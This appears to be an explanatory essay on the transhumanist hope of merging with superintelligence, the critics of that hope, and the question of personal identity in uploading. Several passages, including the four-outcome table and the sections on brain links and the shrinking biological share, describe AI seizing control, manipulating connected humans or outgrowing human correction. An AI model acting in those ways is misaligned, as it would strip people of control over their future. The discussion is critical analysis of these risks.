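# Becoming transhuman through superintelligence: the Singularitarian expectation, its critics, and scenarios of human displacement

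## What Singularitarians and transhumanists expect superintelligence to do for humans

Singularitarians think that technology can create greater-than-human intelligence and that this is desirable if people guide it well. In the stricter sense of the word, they also work to bring it about. Transhumanists favour using technology to raise human abilities beyond their present range, an older and broader project that does not depend on any particular machine. The two groups overlap, and many people in both expect superintelligence to remain beneficial to humanity because humans will use it to enhance themselves, merge with it or reach its level. Critics reply that merging with machines would not secure human values, and that the enhanced beings might not be us. They add that AI may displace humans before the enhancement arrives.

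### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Either an AI or a sufficiently altered human could meet that definition. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers or humanity want, though the two may want different things.

Human enhancement means raising human capacities, whether by drugs, genes, implants, software or emulation. Intelligence amplification is the narrower approach of making people more intelligent with tools or interfaces, rather than building a separate AI. One such tool is a brain-computer interface, which passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a person's mind as software. In the usual proposal, technicians would scan a brain in very fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, add computational models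 of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. Other proposals would replace the living brain gradually. Merger, the loosest of these terms, means any arrangement in which human and machine intelligence become parts of one mind.

A transhuman is a human whose abilities exceed the present human range. A posthuman is a descendant or rebuilt version of human beings, with capacities far beyond those of anyone alive now.

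### Transhumanism before the Singularity

The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). He proposed the word for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, not just through exceptional individuals. He described this as "man remaining man" while realising new possibilities of human nature.

The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who changed his name to FM-2030, saw a transhuman as a "transitional human", a link to a coming posthuman era. *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) lists signs of being one, including prostheses, heavy use of telecommunications and frequent world travel. He never properly explained why such travel would bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

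Max More, a British emigrant to California, began the organised transhumanist movement. He started *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. He also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. His own version, extropianism, combined self-transformation and "boundless expansion" with a libertarian distrust of central authority. The institute's mailing list became the place where people argued about uploading, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the subject academically respectable. The association aimed to make enhancement safe and available to everyone.

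None of this required superintelligence. Transhumanists disagreed about whether AI would ever cause a sudden break in history, and a person could support memory drugs and longer lives while thinking it would not. An argument about machines that design machines linked transhumanist goals to superintelligence.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's four routes

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was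 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, compared the loop of self-improvement to nuclear fission in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The loop runs away if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, stays below 1, a single improvement produces 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, including itself, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, only physical limits cap the total.

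More recent work distinguishes versions of the loop by what AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one driven by better software alone, a second that also needs advances in chip technology, and a third, "full-stack" explosion that also needs AI to improve chip production. None of these requires enhancing human brains, so an intelligence explosion can happen without making anyone more intelligent. The expectation that superintelligence will enhance humans therefore needs a separate basis.

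Many Singularitarians got the idea of the Singularity from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that progress will become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress will include the creation of still more intelligent beings. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future stop working there. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

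Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network might do so together with its users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. People are part of the resulting mind on every route except the first.

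Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. But he thought people could still influence the initial conditions, and he argued for doing so through intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably easier than creating machine intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, and building on ourselves should be simpler than working out what we are and then constructing it from nothing. He suggested mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and displays that would let people use their intuition to guide a computer's search through a hard problem. He considered low-speed direct links to the brain feasible, and noted that even 100 bits per second would help people whom a stroke had left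 unable to communicate freely. He expected links fast enough to add to the brain's own pathways to be much harder to build.

Vinge did more than any other writer to put human enhancement on the list of routes to superintelligence. He had hoped to show that amplification was also the safer route, but admitted that he could not. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, creates "a rather sinister elite". He argued that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, and that enhanced humans would keep this tendency, while a creature designed from scratch might be much kinder. His argument challenges the expectation that enhanced humans would be trustworthy because they are human.

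Vinge asked what people would wish for if they could shape the Singularity as they liked, and answered "that humans themselves would become their own successors". Their knowledge of their origins would temper any injustice. Humans who chose to stay as they were would be treated benignly, and might even be given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Vinge offered this as the most extravagant of hopes, but later writers have often treated it as a forecast.

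### Who counts as a Singularitarian

Mark Plus, a member of the extropian circle, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) rejected that definition as too passive. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable "and works to that end".

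Yudkowsky added two further conditions. First, the Singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with machines, and a Singularitarian had to keep any religious reading of it out of the engineering. Second, a Singularitarian had to accept the same fate as everyone else. Someone who hoped to become the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind would be working towards a Singularity, but Yudkowsky would not call that person a Singularitarian. He allowed that one could be in it "for the godhood", provided one believed that godhood was open to all.

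He hoped for endless growth in mind, intelligence and strength of personality for every human being. He called this prospect Apotheosis and was careful to describe it as a possibility. Superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, and might then break people up for their atoms. He still wanted the Singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and an intelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would also mean more deaths, at a time when about 150,000 people were dying every day.

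In the founding text of the activist movement, Yudkowsky promises enhancement for everyone, but within a few pages of that promise he is also willing to accept a future without human survivors. Even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, he wrote, creating one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age. This is close to successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans even at the cost of human interests.

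The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public and loosened its meaning again. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. Activism is not required. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians", according to the *Singularitarianism* entry on LessWrong, a forum he founded.

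### Merging with AI, or building it first

Kurzweil and the early Yudkowsky both expected superintelligence to raise humans up, but they disagreed about the order in which things would happen.

In Kurzweil's account, humans merge with AI as it grows. Implants that treat disabilities and disease come first, followed by microscopic robots in the bloodstream. These robots initially serve medical purposes, but later versions connect with neurons to sharpen the senses, assist memory and supply virtual reality from inside the nervous system. A person's intelligence then has a biological part that stays roughly the same size and a nonbiological part that grows with computer technology and must eventually predominate. Kurzweil expected the power of the nonbiological part to at least double every year. He resists calling the result posthuman because, to him, being human means belonging to a civilisation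 that seeks to extend its boundaries.

Kurzweil's Singularity differs from Good's intelligence explosion, though people use the same word for both. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separates three ideas. Kurzweil's is accelerating change, in which technology follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise predictions. Vinge's is an event horizon, past which nobody can predict anything, because predicting what a more intelligent mind would do requires being that intelligent. Good's is a feedback loop, in which intelligent minds build more intelligent ones. The mild forms of these ideas support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Extending today's curves to 2099 assumes, contrary to Vinge, that the future beyond superintelligence is predictable and, contrary to Good, that superintelligence will not make progress faster than the curves predict.

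The distinction is less clear than the essay suggests, because Kurzweil also expects machines to improve their own design, in a cycle too fast for any unaided human to follow. But Good expected the intelligence explosion to leave humans behind, whereas Kurzweil expects them to be part of the intelligence that is improving. He has held this view for two decades. The magazine Nautilus, reviewing his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, notes that many futurists use "Singularity" for the moment when AI can direct its own growth, while Kurzweil means a time when technology "will let us merge with the superintelligence". He writes that the AIs will become part of us, so we will be the ones doing what they do. He concludes that an intelligence which grows out of human civilisation will remain human in its values.

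Critics could object to the timetable. In the summary by the book's publisher, Penguin, AI becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and people can connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Unless the connection comes well before 2045, superintelligence will exist for some years before people can merge with it.

In his early plan, Yudkowsky accepted such an interval and tried to make it safe. He favoured building AI quickly, before nanotechnology, because he expected a short planetary war if nanotechnology came first. The AI would have to be friendly, or "aligned" in current terms. An enormously powerful friendly AI might then respect every individual's choices, and humans could grow with its help to whatever level they wanted. The plan depended on the goals of a machine that already exceeded its makers, whereas Kurzweil expects that humans will never face a separate, superior intelligence.

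Yudkowsky has since given up most of that hope. Within months of co-founding the Singularity Institute in 2000, he began to doubt that high intelligence brings benevolence. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, blames much of the public confusion on people not saying which Singularity they mean. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial superintelligence, which writers usually present as a threat to human existence, from a singularity of posthuman superintelligence, which they usually present as deliverance from disease, ageing and hunger. The distinction is useful, but some writers don't follow this pattern. The early Yudkowsky expected artificial superintelligence to bring deliverance, and Vinge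 feared amplified humans. People still confuse the meanings, and the argument extends beyond specialists. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) gathers views on the Singularity from six AI executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Kurzweil and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

### Four outcomes

The expectation of a merger competes with three other accounts of what advanced AI might lead to.

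| Outcome | How it comes about | Who decides what happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Human and machine intelligence become parts of one mind | The combined minds, or whichever part of them predominates |
| Handover | Humans deliberately place aligned AI in positions of control because they expect to benefit | AI, on behalf of humans |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody seizes power, but economies and governments stop needing human labour and consent | AI systems and the institutions that run on them |
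| Takeover | AI systems seize control against human wishes | AI, for its own ends |

Gradual disempowerment and takeover are both forms of displacement, in which humans no longer decide what happens, whether or not they survive. A voluntary handover is also displacement, at least once humans can no longer take back control. One outcome can also lead to another. A society might hand control to AI hoping that AI will then develop the means of merging, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted early on.

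The table leaves out enhancement because people can be enhanced without being in charge. An uploaded engineer, for example, might think a thousand times faster than any biological colleague but run on a computer that belongs to someone else, who could pause, copy or delete her. Vinge's worst case was a whole world like this, in which minds of human ability survive as components of larger systems and some of them only process signals.

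A person might add machinery to their mind until the biological part contributes almost nothing. The resulting mind could govern a great deal and have little in common with anyone now alive. Whether its rule would count as humanity staying in control depends on whether it is still one of us, and people who agree about every technical fact can still disagree about that.

Vinge imagined humans who decline enhancement as apparent masters of godlike slaves. Kurzweil writes that superhuman intelligences will appear to such people as devoted servants, and that looking after these humans will take only a trivial portion of the available intellectual power. In both accounts, unenhanced humans give the orders but depend on the goodwill of the minds that carry them out.

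## The argument that merging with AI keeps it on our side

Kurzweil gave his main reason for trusting superintelligence near the end of *The Singularity Is Near*, in a few paragraphs on protection from "unfriendly" AI. They follow a long discussion of how to contain self-replicating nanotechnology. One proposal there would require microscopic machines to obtain a code before each round of copying, so that an operator could stop them by withholding it. Kurzweil thinks such a barrier can hold back unintelligent machines, but that an intelligent one would find a way around it. He therefore accepts that nothing can give absolute protection against AI that surpasses humans, and relies instead on the way such AI will develop.

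### Kurzweil's premises

The argument is short, and Kurzweil calls it subtle. In steps, it runs:

1. AI that surpasses humans will emerge gradually, from many separate projects.
2. At each step an open market accepts or rejects the result, and this leads the technology to embody widely held human values.
3. The technology becomes part of civilisation's infrastructure, and also of human bodies and brains.
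4. An intelligence that is part of human bodies and brains is part of us.
5. Whatever is part of us shares our values, and goes on sharing them as it grows.

Kurzweil concludes that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He states the first four premises more or less outright. He hardly argues for the fifth, and the conclusion does not follow without it. To conclude that the outcome would be good as well as human, he would also have to assume that human values are safe in a mind with superhuman power.

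He advises fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that the machines that grow out of that society will reflect these values. He admits that this is vague and "certainly not foolproof", and that people don't seem to agree on what human values should be. He also expects the period in which biological and nonbiological intelligence work together to give way to a postbiological era, and he offers only the hope that our values will remain influential then. He defends the strategy as the main one available, arguing that a greater intelligence will always get round measures devised by a lesser one.

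### Altman, Musk and extrapolated volition

Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, argued from conflict instead of markets. If two species both want to be the dominant one, on this planet and beyond, they will fight, because only one can be. He wanted "one team" whose members all care about everyone else's well-being, and so he called a merger probably our best-case scenario. Otherwise he expected humans to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

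Altman counted very different arrangements as a merge: people could plug electrodes into their brains, or they could all become close friends with a chatbot. But his argument only works if humans and AI stop having separate goals, and friends remain separate parties who can come into conflict.

Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has a similar worry. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that *Homo sapiens* pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much more intelligent than they were. He hopes a symbiosis with AI will spread intelligence widely enough to prevent a monopoly.

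Musk's own contribution to the argument is about communication speed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second on average over a day, and said that an AI communicating at terabits per second would find talking to a human like talking to a tree. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later interview, reports his estimate that human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second. It also reports his claim that any technology that helps people communicate faster will improve the alignment between people and machines.

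A third approach keeps the AI separate from humans and has it act on what people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky (2004) gave an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

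Yudkowsky defined the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to our own ideals and had matured further together. The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed, estimate how their wishes would change under those conditions, and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky used three measures to limit the AI's authority to act. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. He argued that as these increase, the AI's authority to do something should weaken much faster than its authority to prevent something. If our remote future selves hugely valued cheesecake for reasons we could not grasp, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not filling everyone's life with them.

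Yudkowsky presented this as a starting procedure that humanity could use to choose a better one. He worried that the extrapolated wishes of 80% of humanity might favour shutting out the other 20%, and he saw no way to rule this out without imposing his own values on everyone. He considered letting a "Last Judge" see the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He also warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

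*Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists four ways to give a superintelligence acceptable motives, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Builders could specify the goals directly, or domesticate the system by keeping its ambitions small. They could also give the system a procedure for working out what its goals should be (indirect normativity), or start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent (augmentation). Extrapolated volition is a case of indirect normativity. Merging is a kind of augmentation, provided that the human's motives end up controlling the combined mind.

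Both approaches involve a more intelligent version of a person. Under extrapolated volition, the AI only predicts this version, and can discount the prediction if it is too far from anything the real person would recognise. In a merger, the real person changes and whoever emerges makes the decisions, with no equivalent of Yudkowsky's limit on how far that version can diverge from the original person.

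### What market acceptance selects for

Kurzweil's second premise requires customers to notice when AI works against them, and to reject it. Altman offers a counterexample from his own life. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. The algorithms optimise for whatever their creators choose, and he found them very hard to resist. He was extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. These products had repeatedly succeeded in the market, but that success shows only that people chose them, just as a sale in the diamond example would show only that Fred paid for box A.

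Competition may also remove safeguards. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. If he is right, a market could select for human values in small matters, such as politeness, but against them where they limit what a machine can do.

Market testing also works best when companies can withdraw a product that turns out badly. Yet Kurzweil himself cites Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI once it is strong, so the first design has to be right. That requirement is hard to reconcile with trial and error. Gradual progress helps as long as each step is reversible, but the most important steps here may not be. Researchers can directly test whether commercial training has given today's AI systems goals that people would endorse.

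### What a faster link would carry

In both interviews Musk assumed that the AI was already friendly. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that even in the most benign case, the AI would get bored waiting for people to finish a sentence. According to 每经网, he said that the exchange would be too slow even with an AI willing to serve. A faster link would remove a delay in dealing with an AI that already wants to help, but it would not make the AI want to help.

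David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and that action also requires a desire. Bostrom holds a related view of AI, the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A detailed feed from someone's brain would help an AI that wanted to serve that person, but it would also help one that wanted to manipulate them, just as listening closely helps a con artist learn what a victim wants. Immanuel Kant, however, held that a fully rational being would also be moral. David Chalmers, who discussed both views in 2010, leaned towards Hume but was not certain. If Kant was right, a superintelligence might become benevolent whether or not anyone merged with it.

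Greater bandwidth helps with misunderstanding, which is a real but narrower problem. Even with implants, Musk's figures suggest that humans would communicate far more slowly than AI. At 100 bits per second, a person would need about 317 years to pass on what an AI sends in one second at a terabit per second. Musk thought in 2024 that implants might reach a megabit per second in five years, which would cut that time to eleven and a half days. He also granted that slow speech may be useful because it forces people to identify what matters most in an idea, and that faster communication would probably make them more verbose.

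Bostrom argues that sending more data into a brain would not make a person think much faster unless all the tissue that interprets the data were upgraded too. The human retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them.

The direction of the connection also matters. *The Merge*, a magazine story by the journalist Ashlee Vance about Neuralink's first patient, describes him as having AI fused into his brain. The implant's electrodes read signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor by thinking. This has restored abilities he lost to paralysis, but as a link between minds the implant works like a mouse, letting him give a computer instructions without changing the purpose of its software.

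A link that also wrote to the brain might carry goals from the machine to the person. Kurzweil expected that governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor software running in people's brains, and he called the potential for abuse obvious. In an imaginary conversation in the same book, he conceded that hackers might alter the microscopic robots meant to protect people. A machine that changed human wishes to match its own goals would prevent conflict and satisfy Altman's condition that there be only one team, but human values would be gone.

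### The shrinking biological share

Kurzweil's yearly doubling would quickly shrink the biological share of a merged mind. If the biological part stays at 1, while the machine part starts at 1 and doubles every year, then after *n* years the machine part is 2ⁿ and the biological share is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

| Years | Biological part | Machine part | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
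| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 1 in 33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,025 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,577 |

These numbers weaken the claim that humans will keep control by merging with AI. Suppose that the number of choices the combined mind makes grows in proportion to its machine part, and that the person can consider all of them at the start. After ten years, the person can consider only about one in a thousand. The machine part will also have selected those choices, described the options and predicted the results. If its goals differ slightly from the person's, the person may never see the choices that would reveal the difference. Kurzweil's principle that a greater intelligence gets around measures devised by a lesser one was about machines and their makers, but it is hard to see why it would not also apply to a machine and a person joined in one mind.

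The table measures capacity, though, and the more capable part of a mind does not always set its goals. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the older limbic system, which produces basic drives, yet works mostly to satisfy it. In this picture, phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other two, and a superintelligence might serve them as well, with humans as its "source of will". Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* makes the same suggestion in reply to Bostrom, saying that machines could do most of the thinking while the connected brains act as the centre for values and goals.

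This is a good reply to the arithmetic, because it shows that a small, slow part can steer a large, fast one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, in bodies where neither could survive alone. A machine layer would come from a company, with whatever goals its training had produced. Merging was supposed to spare us the alignment problem, but someone would still have to solve it by building the layer so that it treated signals from the brain as final, kept doing so through twenty doublings, and did not learn to produce those signals itself.

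Merging also raises the question of which part of a person should be in charge. When Fridman objected that people want more than pleasure, Musk answered that the wish for power is probably limbic too, and that only some people want to relieve suffering. An AI devoted to keeping limbic systems happy would serve human appetites very well. Yudkowsky designed extrapolated volition partly to avoid this. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, but a merger has no filter for such wishes unless someone adds one.

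Human values could also survive if the machine part adopted the person's values while the two parts were still equal. The biological share could then fall to nothing without changing what the whole mind wants. But after the first few years, the biological part would be too small to correct the machine part, so the case for trusting the combined mind would have to rest on the machine part's values.

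### Whether AI would wait for the merger

Chalmers described four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI far beyond their level: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans live apart from the AI systems, perhaps in a virtual world of their own. Under inferiority, they share a world with them as lesser beings. Under integration, they become superintelligent themselves. He thought isolation would feel like cutting oneself off from progress. He thought inferiority might be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster, and that it threatened to make human lives seem less significant. He much preferred integration, which would make humans the machines' peers. He added that keeping up in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological core altogether.

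People might first create superhuman intelligence by merging with AI, or the merger might come after superhuman AI already exists. In the second case, Chalmers suggested, the AI might bring about the merger because its designers had made it value human enhancement. The AI would then have been aligned before the merger, so the merger could not be what aligned it. On the timetable in Kurzweil's 2024 book, the merger comes after superhuman AI.

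Bostrom gave a reason to expect human-level AI before brain implants that greatly raise intelligence. Implants carry risks of infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline. A severely disabled patient may accept those risks, but a healthy person would not without a very large benefit. Healthy people can already get most of the benefits by looking at a screen and typing. An implant that greatly raised someone's intelligence would have to do most of what a brain does. Building one would require human-level AI, which could run on an ordinary computer without surgery.

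His argument is strongest against a complete merger and weaker against a partial one. A device that did a few things better than the brain might be worth having well before anyone could build a whole artificial mind. Treatments for blindness or memory loss could also lead gradually to enhancements, with patients paying for the early versions. The medical risks may fall too. In Reason's scenario, injected nanobots do the connecting later this century. But these possibilities show only that merging might be possible. Kurzweil's argument also requires the devices to arrive before AI surpasses unenhanced people, and companies can keep developing AI without waiting for surgical trials.

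Musk and Altman would say that the merger is already under way. Musk calls anyone with a phone a cyborg, and according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman was writing by 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". Using a phone can be called a merger, but it does not align the phone, or the company that wrote its software, with the owner's goals. It therefore gives no assurance about an AI's values, and a merger close enough to give that assurance has not started.

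### Human values with superhuman power

Even if the link works, arrives in time, and leaves the human's values in charge, the result could still be dangerous. Vinge doubted that amplified humans would be safe, since human origins do not guarantee safety, but Kurzweil's conclusion relies on that guarantee. Vinge did not show, however, that a mind built from scratch would be gentler than an enhanced human.

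Chalmers made a more careful case for human origins. He argued that enhanced or uploaded people would probably keep their basic human values. Those values are imperfect, but "these are at least imperfections that we understand well". A superhuman AI that was merely indifferent to some human value would be worse, because in the long run nobody could expect the world to respect that value. This seems right if we compare a typical human with an AI whose goals were picked at random. It is less convincing if the AI's makers have worked hard on its motives. The argument also relies on an understanding of human flaws that comes from people with roughly equal abilities, who can outvote, arrest or outlive one another.

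Values might also change. Chalmers expected the same basic drive to produce different behaviour in new circumstances. For example, uploads who care about their own survival might come to value uploads above other people. Whoever ran an upload might make many copies of it or adjust its values later. Vinge thought that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to grow, and wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for the person it had been once it was great enough. Whether it would still be that person is a separate question, because a mind might clearly remember being human and no longer care much about humans.

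One answer is to enhance many people, so that they keep each other in check as people do now. This is roughly what Musk means by democratising intelligence, and it would address Vinge's fear of an elite. Whether it works depends on who gets access. The Nation questions who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and predicts that rich technologists would keep everyone else out. That is a guess about motives, but whoever owned the hardware would have power over the minds on it, whatever their motives. Even with universal access, people would differ in speed and memory, and those who enhanced themselves first could use their advantage to stay ahead.

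The economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for advanced AI to obey the law than to share human values, and the same might hold for enhanced people. Chalmers replied that a system much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws. Legal limits are therefore most effective while the gap in power is small, which is an argument for raising human abilities slowly and by modest amounts.

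### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Some people who doubt that merging would make superintelligence safe still want to enhance humans before building it. Chalmers advised approaching the Singularity by starting with human-based AI, if possible. Yudkowsky used to favour building the AI first. When a reader asked him in 2004 why humanity should not improve itself instead of relying on an AI, he answered that extrapolated volition would give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up.

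He and Soares now favour reversing this. They see making people more intelligent as a promising use of the time their proposed halt would provide. They think aligning a superintelligence is too hard for present-day researchers, who cannot reliably tell a plan that will work from one that only looks good. People with greatly enhanced intelligence might be able to tell, and they would start with human motives that nobody had to engineer.

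The methods they could use are mostly biological. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, better nutrition offers modest gains, while genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One genetic method is iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into a single human generation. Another, known as "spell-checking", would remove the mutations common in every human genome. None of these methods connects anyone to an AI, so the resulting mind has no machine part and the argument about a shrinking human share does not apply.

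Vinge's worry still applies, but with less force. Enhanced researchers might be ambitious or ruthless, but at first they would be only somewhat more able than the cleverest people alive, and others could still oppose them. What they went on to build may be a greater danger. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, includes both the argument that enhancement would help us prepare for superintelligence and the argument that enhancement is itself an existential risk because it is one way of reaching superintelligence. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* notes that smarter people could also speed up work on AI. So the plan only makes sense if the enhanced researchers work on alignment while everyone holds off on building superintelligence.

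Kurzweil would reject such a halt. He thought giving up broad areas of technology prolongs suffering and makes the dangers worse, because development continues underground. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a commentary on AI policy, objects that strict limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will take the gamble, and says merging with machines is one of the things humans will need to keep their grasp on the world.

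Enhancing people first also takes a long time. A child born after embryo selection in 2028 would be unlikely to do independent research before the early 2050s, well after Kurzweil's date for superintelligence. Implants or treatments for adults might be quicker, but nobody has shown that they can raise a healthy person's intelligence by close to the amount required. Unless AI turns out to be much harder to build than its builders expect, the enhanced researchers will be ready in time only if governments stop the race first, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to do.

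## Would the enhanced being still be us, and would we want it?

The case for merging with AI assumes that the person who begins the process is still there when it ends. Kurzweil's conclusion that AI will share our values because it will be us depends on this assumption, and so does Chalmers's wish for humans to become the machines' peers. Even someone sure of surviving might not want the resulting life if it had little room for what they care about now.

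### What makes a later person the same person

An exact duplicate of someone is not the same person. Even if identical twins matched molecule for molecule, they would be two people, and one could die while the other survived. Theories of personal identity are meant to explain what, besides likeness, links a person today to one particular person in the future.

Bodily theories of personal identity require the brain, or the whole living organism, to survive. Psychological theories require the later person's memories, beliefs and intentions to resemble the earlier person's and to come from them through a chain of mental causes. On a third view, held by the eighteenth-century theologian Joseph Butler, identity is a further fact beyond body and psychology. It does not come in degrees, and it seems to need something like an indivisible soul. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With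 AI?*, add a view they trace to the Buddha and Hume, that there is no self to survive or perish.

Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" and argues that he cannot persist as a particular set of molecules, since by his figures even neurons replace all of theirs within a month. In a passage that the philosopher Susan Schneider quotes in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which can last for years although the water changes every millisecond. Schneider treats patternism as a computational version of the psychological theory of personal identity. On this view, a person's essence is the algorithm that the brain computes, including its memory, attention and reasoning, and silicon could run it as well as neurons can.

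Philosophers remain divided over these theories. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological theory, 17% a biological one and 12% a further fact. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. Supporters of psychological theories leaned towards survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological theories leaned towards death by 70% to 12%.

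### Three ways of leaving the brain

In the gradual procedure that Chalmers describes, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next. In the destructive procedure, technicians freeze the brain and cut it into layers to scan it. The third procedure produces an equally good scan without harming the brain, so the original person survives.

| Theory | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Copy that spares the original |
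|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | The person dies, at no obvious moment | The person dies | Only the original is the person |
| Patternism | The person survives | The person survives | Both are the person, though they are two people |
| Psychological continuity, with no branching allowed | The person survives | The person survives | Read strictly, neither is the person |
| Closest continuer (a person survives as the later being most closely related to them) | The person survives | The upload is the person | Only the original is the person |
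| Further fact or soul | Unknown | Unknown | Probably only the original |

The last column causes the most trouble. If the original and the copy were both the person who existed before the copying, they would have to be the same person as each other, and they plainly aren't. A rule against branching removes the contradiction, but it makes survival depend on events elsewhere, since an upload would be you only as long as nobody made a second one.

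### Whether anyone would be there

Uploading would not be survival worth having if the upload felt nothing, so the first question is whether uploads could be conscious. Chalmers imagines a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced by parts that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, so the patient behaves as before and reports no change. He concludes that experience would remain throughout, because he finds the alternatives too strange to take seriously. If experience vanished at a single replacement, one tiny part would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded gradually, a patient who now saw only in black and white would go on sincerely describing colours.

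His argument assumes that computation can reproduce everything a neuron does, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. It also relies on our finding certain outcomes incredible. That reaction shows how closely we tie our concept of experience to what people do and say, but it can't show what the patient would feel.

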